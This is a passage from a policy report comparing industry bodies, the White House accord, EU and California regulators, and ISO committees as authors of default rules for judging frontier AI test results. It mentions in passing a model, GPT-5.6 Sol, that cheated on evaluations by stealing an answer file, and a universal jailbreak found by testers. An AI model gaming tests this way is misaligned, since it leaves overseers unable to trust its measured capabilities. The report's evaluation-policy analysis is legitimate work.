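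Supervision of this kind takes time. The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to approve a change or open proceedings on it, but it can extend the process to as many as 240 days. If a quarterly update to an AI test took that long, two more updates would fall due before it was approved. The Act lets some filings, including interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. An AI body could use a similar process for its list of tests and keep full review for the rules on what to conclude from them.

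A federal appeals court has also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), it held that FINRA probably may not expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private body that could keep a model off the US market would probably face the same challenge, so the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan seems to need the backing of a government agency.

### From a federal order to a private authority

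Hassabis told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" things from the Trump administration and hoped to see the body operating before the end of the year. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to 李 (2026), who summarises reporting by The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, draws on the same reporting but blames a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

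The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the three companies' talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the labs to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not seem to have launched.

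Most of the tasks 李 lists are procedural. The Authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises. This last task is the closest to writing defaults, because a promise to test "adequately" means little until someone decides what counts as adequate.

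The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group was also considering candidates to lead the Authority, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Nobody had yet approached some of the people under consideration. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise, but METR's value as an outside evaluator depends on its independence from the labs, and Barnes would be advising a body that three of them had founded.

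### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Some accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which are two halves of one title. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the executives signed a single one-page document.

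The companies commit to four layers of control. They monitor their models during training and deployment, looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems described in them.

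The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods an auditor should use, or whether anyone will publish the results. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intends, so a company whose default treats every uncertain score as safe could pass its audit if it applied that default consistently.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, defends this looseness. Companies can adapt as the technology changes and choose a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks them. But the FTC would need a specific promise to enforce, and the accord gives companies the same reason as SB 53 to keep their promises vague.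 Cato also complains that the accord leaves unclear when and how the government may intervene.

At a later meeting, on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. The auditors are therefore due about a month before the standards. That could be useful if they help to write the standards, though it would make them less independent when checking them.

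The accord is closer to the developers' own frameworks than to Hassabis's body, because each company writes its own internal standards. It is linked to the idea of an industry body because the companies also promise to meet regularly and develop shared standards and best practices. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Government's role | Power over a firm that refuses |
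|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No formal role | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Federal oversight | Could keep a model off the US market, once testing is mandatory |
| FINRA | Member firms, through fees | The SEC reviews its rules and penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Presumably the founding labs | None at first | Founders have not set it out |
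| White House accord | Each company pays for its own audit | Trump signed it, but no agency supervises it | None, unless the FTC acts on a broken promise |

### The objections, and the founders' replies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez has interests of his own, and his company's framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI graded, but his motives don't determine whether the complaint is valid.

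Hassabis answers that smaller developers would be exempt, and that any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. He expects firms to want the title for its prestige. The exemption deals with the cost to small firms today, but it does less for a firm that hopes to reach the frontier in two years and would then have to follow rules written by its competitors. One remedy is to reserve seats for small firms, as FINRA does, and Hassabis wants open-source representatives on his board. The Authority's founders had not yet decided how membership would work.

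The Authority also has the opposite problem: it may include too few of the firms that matter. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. If the purpose is to reassure each lab that its rivals are being careful, leaving out a rival as large as Meta defeats much of that purpose. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination.

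Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. An agreement among competitors to delay products or accept the same costly safeguards can look like a conspiracy against customers. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that labs can coordinate on safety. Cato hopes the FTC will enforce the accord, but the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that it could look like "moat digging".

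FINRA's founders had an easier task because Congress had already authorized such bodies and put the SEC in charge of them. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates, which would normally be a plain antitrust violation, because the SEC had the power to review those rates. By going ahead without government oversight, the three labs give up their best protection against the charge of being a cartel.

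The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to the arrangement itself. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the deepest technical expertise is inside the labs and should inform the rules, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI wants mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets. Section 8 examines the evidence that industry money sways the people who write rules, and Section 10 examines a proposal to pay for specifications with non-industry money.

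Hassabis anticipated some of this. He told Axios that independent experts, including Turing Award winners, should hold a majority on the board, and the secret tests would keep the labs from steering the results. On government oversight, the founders can fairly reply that they asked for it and did not get it. Amodei had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. He has since written an essay, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, that sets out five things AI legislation should include. This reasonably defends the founders' motives, but it doesn't make the Authority any more independent. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

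Elon Musk has suggested having the labs test one another's models before release. A rival has an incentive to find flaws that a developer would rather miss, so its bias would be towards caution. But the arrangement would also give each lab an early look at its competitors' best work and a pretext for delaying it, and Ferguson would presumably object to that.

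## The case for governments: institutes, regulators and legislatures

Many critics of the labs' planned standards body want governments to write the rules instead. Only a government can order a company to give access to a model, bind unwilling developers, and answer to the people who bear the risk. So far, governments have adopted very few binding defaults for frontier AI, and most official guidance on testing is voluntary.

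### What a government can do that a company cannot

A law with large enough fines can assure a careful firm that its rivals will comply too, which removes the worry that holds it back. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above about $13 billion, the maximum fine would exceed the $400 million needed to deter the cheating firm in Section 3's example.

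A regulator can also examine a model without the developer's consent. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access, and a 2026 implementing regulation requires each demand to specify the technical means, the tools and the deadline. METR, by contrast, saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Governments are also more accountable than companies to the people at risk. A default determines how often assessors will miss a dangerous model, and the people whom an epidemic or a cyberattack would harm have no say in a company's framework. They can at least vote out a government. Elections are a weak check, since none will be decided by how to score test runs in which a model cheated. But a regulator usually has to publish its proposals, take comments and defend the result in court, and a company doesn't have to do any of this.

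### Institutes that test and advise

The public bodies with the most testing experience have no power to bind developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models that companies choose to give them. Their work can be very good. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests) and published the result.

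The institutes' written guidance mostly covers method. AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they do, and explain why that evidence is enough. In January 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft on automated benchmark tests. The draft advises evaluators to report the statistical uncertainty in their scores and to limit their claims to what the tests support.

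An evaluator who followed both documents exactly would produce a careful confidence interval and a reasoned argument, but would still have no rule for what to conclude when the interval straddles a threshold. The guidance improves the evidence that goes into a default but leaves the choice of default to the developer. It is also voluntary, so in the Red Book's terms it is a recommendation.

The institutes could do more without any new powers. If AISI and CAISI announced that they would count every cheating attempt as a failure and treat the resulting scores as lower bounds, companies and journalists would have a common convention to compare against. Developers might well adopt it, since many already want the institutes' approval before a launch.

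### The EU's compute presumption

The clearest default that a legislature has written for AI is based on training computation. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

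To get a sense of the figure, take 10,000 advanced chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second at best, and suppose they average 40% of that. Together they would reach 10^25 in

10^25 / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Many companies can afford that now.

Computation is a useful measure because it can be estimated early, even though it is not dangerous in itself. A developer has test scores only once it has a model to test, but it plans its computing budget months in advance. *Recital 112* of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives this planning as the reason for expecting early notice. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines make clear that notice can be due before training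 ends.

The provider may then try to rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Evidence can include benchmark results and scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the classification stands.

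This is a default in the Red Book's sense, but the Act is vague about how much evidence a departure needs. The Act's phrase "sufficiently substantiated" has the same weakness as the undefined "definitive evidence" in the American rule on benign tumours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in some of the detail. They are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

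The Act also allows departures that raise the estimate of risk, which none of the EPA departures in Section 1 did. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. A provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider such a designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

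Legislators set the starting figure, and the Commission can change it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act by objecting within a few months. In Recital 111, the legislators called 10^25 an initial threshold and asked the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to consult scientists, industry and civil society about the indicators.

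The rule has two limits. Computation is a rough proxy for ability, and it becomes rougher as developers learn to get more from each operation. California's expert report of June 2025 favored combining several measures for that reason. The second limit, which matters more for the defaults in this report, is that the presumption helps the Commission identify which models need a full risk assessment but doesn't help assessors interpret the results. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol is far above the 10^25 threshold, an assessor would still have to decide how to count its cheating.

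### The EU Code of Practice

The EU left those harder choices to its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office ran the process and chose independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. More than a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups contributed. The experts submitted the Code to the Commission on 10 July 2025 (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, judged it an adequate way to comply with the Act. This resembles the arrangement the Red Book committee had wanted, in which experts draft the rules and public officials adopt them.

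Providers can choose whether to sign, but they must comply with the Act either way. Meta announced that it would not sign, PPC Land reported, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. According to the European Commission, providers that don't sign must instead report how they intend to comply.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may continue to develop or sell the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after applying a "safety margin".

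That margin has to allow for three sources of error. The tests may have understated what the model can do. The model may improve after the assessment, for example when users give it better tools. And the safeguards may fail, or someone may get around them. The Code therefore sets a cautious default by requiring a company to assume that its evidence is probably too favourable, but it lets the company choose the size of the margin.

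Suppose a company applied a twofold margin to the invented 50-hour threshold from Section 1 and treated it as reached at 25 hours. Under METR's standard scoring, Sol's best estimate of 11.3 hours is below 25 hours, but the top of its confidence interval, 40 hours, is above it. Two signatories could therefore follow the Code faithfully, apply the same margin to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because one used the best estimate and the other used the top of the interval.

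The Code is more exact about models that resemble earlier ones. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given danger if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must have enough information about it to make the comparison.

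A company that meets the conditions can skip some of the work, including bringing in outside evaluators for that danger. The rule therefore lets a company rely on a model's similarity to another model, but only with evidence that the similarity extends to the dangerous abilities. Meta's rule for minor modifications, described in Section 2, is looser. The Code's weak point is the phrase "no material risk", because the company first judges what is material, and the AI Office sees the reasoning only afterwards, in the company's report on the model.

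### Voluntary review in Washington

The United States has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order provides for government review of frontier models before release, but only if developers volunteer them. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the wider federal approach as mostly voluntary and led by industry. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none had become law when he wrote in November.

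Oversight that summer was less voluntary than the order suggests. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, fears about cyberattacks twice pushed officials into improvised regulation that restricted or delayed access, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These episodes are the best argument that governments can act quickly when frightened. They are also a good reason to write the rules beforehand, since a company facing an improvised order cannot know what evidence would satisfy officials.

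Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power from its first day to block model releases. In the same article, Axios contrasts this with Hassabis's standards body and with Sam Altman's proposal for an international forum like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Amodei's agency would reverse the usual default for AI. An airliner stays on the ground until its manufacturer has shown that it meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

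Aviation also shows how specific a regulator's default can be. The FAA expects catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers generally take to mean about one per billion flight hours. A second rule, which works even where failure statistics are poor, requires the designer to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that seems, and to show that the aircraft would survive.

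An AI regulator could borrow the idea and require a developer to show that a model would do no catastrophic harm if any one safeguard failed. That would be a much firmer rule than a safety margin of unstated size. But safeguards against a clever model tend to fail together. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If instead the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail one time in 200. Aircraft engineers have spent decades learning which parts fail together, but AI developers have hardly started learning this about their safeguards.

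The FAA is also less independent than the comparison implies. It delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, an arrangement congressional investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

### California's plan for state standards

California has moved closer than Washington to having a public body write binding rules, though its existing law, SB 53, still leaves the rules to each company. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with public bodies checking what the companies disclose. It argues that acting too early might entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's many co-authors, is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

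In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. As CIO Dive reported, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a stricter one for emerging best practice. That commission would have been the closest thing in America to a public body that writes default inference rules for AI.

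California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, instead refers to the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verifier. Newsom also gave the agency two months to consult national experts on stronger laws, including whether verifiers should work permanently inside the labs.

Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman were outside advisers on *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report. Its main recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

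Under this plan, the state would write the standards and licensed verifiers would turn them into testing procedures, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. The verifiers would have access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would solve the publication problem that METR had with Sol, at least for regulators.

It also puts much of the authorship somewhere new. A state standard might require a developer to show that a model cannot automate AI research. Whoever writes the test then decides whether a cheating run counts as a failure, so the verifiers would draft many of the actual defaults, and different verifiers could draft different ones. Suppose five verifiers each have a 30% chance of passing a doubtful model, independently of one another. A developer that could approach all five would find at least one to pass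 it with probability

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

If the state assigned a single verifier at random, the figure would stay at 30%. The report seems to recognise the danger. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, it calls for the state to consider assigning evaluations itself, and to be able to revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

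Assigning verifiers would reduce shopping around but would not make their results comparable. To do that, the state would have to write the inference rules into its standards, or at least require every verifier to use the same rules.

The report also proposes letting officials order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, if there is "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, the company could challenge it in court, and officials would have to lift it when the danger passed. The default is therefore that a model keeps running when the evidence is merely worrying. OpenAI set itself a lower bar when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. The higher bar makes sense for an order that could cut off millions of users, but it means the precautionary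 defaults have to apply earlier, in the standards for testing and release.

None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The legislative calendar makes that very unlikely. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that all bills from the last session died on 30 November. The new legislature meets on 7 December for about two hours to organise itself, then breaks until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

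CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that by the start of December, Newsom said four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills from the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed one that would establish safety standards and require evaluations. McNerney's bill is more relevant here, because a legislature that writes standards has to decide how much of the inference to put in them. Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills pass. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards" and independent verification.

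### Who controls the government author

In September 2026, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Fortune that an American AI agency could not be independent. He reads Trump v. Slaughter, which the Supreme Court decided that June, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block releases, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to a Treasury official. Gadinis points out that all three would ultimately answer to an official whom the President can fire at will. President Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

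The record supports his worry. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission centred on standards and innovation. A month later the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI risk framework. Those topics have little to do with bioweapons, but the same officials could as easily have told NIST how to treat an uncertain test score.

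Political control reaches some kinds of rule more easily than others.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who could weaken it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CAISI | Nobody | The Commerce Department, at any time |
| A federal AI regulation (none exists) | Every developer the statute covers | The President, through the agency's head, after public comment and with reasons that a court accepts |
| EU compute presumption | Providers of models on the EU market | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
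| California's baseline standards (proposed) | Large developers | A state agency, within limits the legislature sets |

The best reply to Gadinis is that a default protects against political control. An official who wants to clear a favoured company's model can do so quietly if every case depends on judgement, but has to change the rule in public if a regulation fixes how to read the evidence. In 1981 the Reagan administration's road-safety agency repealed a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Two years later, in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the repeal. The repeal failed even though the President could have fired the agency's head at any time.

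The reply is weaker on enforcement. Under Heckler v. Chaney (1985), courts will seldom make an agency enforce its own rules. A President who disliked an AI default could leave it in place and tell the agency to approve every departure or ignore violations. It is therefore fairly safe to let a federal agency draft and adopt defaults, but not to let it control departures from them. That suggests giving outsiders a formal role in approving departures, much as the Red Book committee proposed.

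Gadinis would prefer an independent standards board like those that govern accounting (see Section 5). He also argues that governments don't really write the rules, because the EU's AI Act copied the companies' safety governance system "almost intact". He has a point about the Act's risk assessments, which look much like the companies' frameworks. But legislators wrote the compute presumption, which places the burden on the provider and comes with a power to designate smaller models.

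State governments and the EU don't answer to the President, but he can still put pressure on them. In December 2025, for example, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State officials also have their own ambitions. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls Newsom a likely presidential contender with a mixed record on AI regulation, since he vetoed an earlier safety bill before signing SB 53. A governor might prefer strict defaults to look tough on AI companies, or loose ones to attract their investment.

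## The case for standards organizations

One advantage of having a formal standards organization write the defaults is that they would be harder for individual politicians to change. A President can pressure an agency and a governor can redraft a state plan, but neither can do much about a document that dozens of countries have voted on. Formal standards organizations write technical documents by a fixed procedure and publish them for anyone to adopt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. The members of these organizations are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which is the US member of ISO.

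NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, develops voluntary guidance through workshops and public comment. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to private standards bodies to finish, leaving adoption to others.

### From proposal to publication

The procedural directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps for an international standard.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
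|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating countries normally vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds in favour, with at least four or five countries supplying experts |
| Working draft | The experts write the text | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks, often on several drafts | The chair judges that there is consensus |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
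| Final draft, if the text has changed technically | All national bodies vote for six weeks | The same majorities |

ISO says that working group members act as independent experts, while countries cast the later votes. The European process is similar. According to Standards Norway, it includes a three-month public enquiry and a weighted national vote, after which each country must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with the European one.

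Supporters like this procedure because a committee has to respond to every comment it receives. International non-profits can join as "liaisons", which cannot vote but whose comments get the same treatment as a country's. Google DeepMind gave no explanation when it removed the numbers from its threshold for AI research. A committee that did the same would have to respond if a country asked why.

Standards are also readily adopted across borders. The SC 42 meeting in Singapore in April 2026 drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including the United States and China, according to InDiplomacy (2026). This matters because a default that only American labs followed would do little about a dangerous Chinese model. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a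 legislature that cites one avoids a trade dispute and the work of drafting its own rule.

The openness has limits. ISO sells its standards, so the public usually has to pay to read the rules that protect it. A proposal for a new standard also has to show demand. AI Standards Hub gives market need as an example of what justifies a project, which is a slightly odd test for a rule about dangers that companies may prefer to ignore.

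### What the existing AI standards prescribe

The two most relevant standards date from 2023. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against it. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the catalogue entry for the draft European version, describes it as applicable to "any organization, regardless of size, type and nature". A standard that has to suit both OpenAI and a small business with a chatbot is unlikely to specify how to score a model that cheats on an evaluation by stealing the answer file.

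The standard does require an organization to define its own process for assessing risk, and to design it so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results. This is useful because a company that discarded cheating runs in May and counted them as failures in June would have to justify the change. But two companies could each choose a different convention, apply it consistently for years, and both earn the certificate.

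ISO/IEC 23894 gives non-binding guidance on managing AI risk. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) notes that it "can be customised to any organisation and its context". But a default inference rule is useful only if assessors can't customise it whenever the answer is inconvenient. The standard recommends a process for managing risk and doesn't prescribe any inferences.

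Ziosi and colleagues add that both were written mainly with narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Newer projects try to catch up:

- **Generative AI.** ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* on the risks of generative AI concedes that "there are still some gaps" in the existing standards, including 23894. One of its main complaints is that no standard defines which party is responsible for which risk, which is again a question about management.
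- **Testing methods.** Singapore's proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws. A standard on testing is a natural place for a rule about cheating runs.
- **Frontier models.** ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sought contributors in June to a standard on exactly the models this report is about. The work goes through INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project and promised that it would keep risk management in pace with the technology.

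The ANSI project is the best opportunity of the three. But it could easily produce another process document, because the Forum's reports mostly describe what its members already do.

### Where standards and frontier practice conflict

Writing defaults into a standard would also mean settling some disagreements between established risk management and the labs' frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues find that the clearest are over thresholds and baselines.

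Even the word "risk" has two definitions in international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard that accompanies 23894, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI. They are surely right, because a company's objectives might include launching before a rival, and a possible delay would then count as a risk under ISO 31000.

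Safety industries set their thresholds in the same terms, probability and harm. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which leave out much of what determines the harm, such as who wants to misuse a model and how easily they could. A model that anyone can download is much riskier than the same model behind a monitored website, but both cross the same capability threshold.

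Mature industries separate the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains afterwards, and compare both with fixed criteria. AI labs often estimate marginal risk instead, each against a baseline it chooses itself. Comparing a new system with existing ones has a precedent in European transport regulation, where a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But GAMAB allows no increase in risk, so a lab that accepts a "small" increase over its rival's last model is following a much looser rule.

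Established standards also combine separate risks into an overall assessment of the system, while the labs' frameworks tend to treat each risk separately. Nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to fail a model.

Ziosi and colleagues name standards bodies among those who should work on acceptance criteria, shared measures of risk and consistent thresholds. They deliberately propose no solutions, so they do not endorse having standards bodies write the default rules alone. If anything, their examples suggest dividing the work. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and technical committees help work out how to show that an aircraft meets that limit.

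Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford workshop, likewise call who sets the levels "an important political question" that governments currently leave to the companies. A committee could adopt their order of preference among methods without answering that question. Under this order, assessors should estimate the probability and severity of harm where they can, work from representative scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and use capability thresholds only when scenarios fail too. This is close to a default, but it covers which method to use rather than what to conclude from it.

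### The presumption of conformity

In the EU, a voluntary standard can acquire considerable legal force. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a "harmonised standard". Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it meets those requirements.

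The Act extends this to general-purpose models. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard is published, and the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver one. The standards bodies are running late, as Section 9 discusses, and their AI work so far has focused on high-risk uses such as hiring rather than frontier models.

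The presumption of conformity holds until somebody rebuts it, as a default inference rule does, but it concerns the provider's legal position rather than the model's danger. Suppose a harmonised standard required developers to document how they scored cheating. If one developer discarded the runs in which the model cheated, another counted them as failures, and both documented this, the authorities would have to presume that both had met the requirement. This would hold even if their estimates of the same model differed sixfold, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The presumption also favours the provider, unlike the EU's compute presumption, which the provider has to rebut.

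If the standard specified how to score cheating, the presumption of conformity would give companies a strong reason to use that rule. The Commission could ask for such a rule in its request to the standards bodies. Without that request, the presumption mostly gives legal weight to whatever process the committee agreed on.

### A public failure rate and a standard test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) proposed in April to divide the work between the public and engineers. After public deliberation, an authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the conditions in which it applies. For a car's automatic brakes, those conditions might include glare and a scratched lens. They compare δ to a speed limit, which implies that society accepts the accidents that still happen below it. ISO, the engineering body IEEE, and the European aviation body EUROCAE would turn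 the agreed figure into standards.

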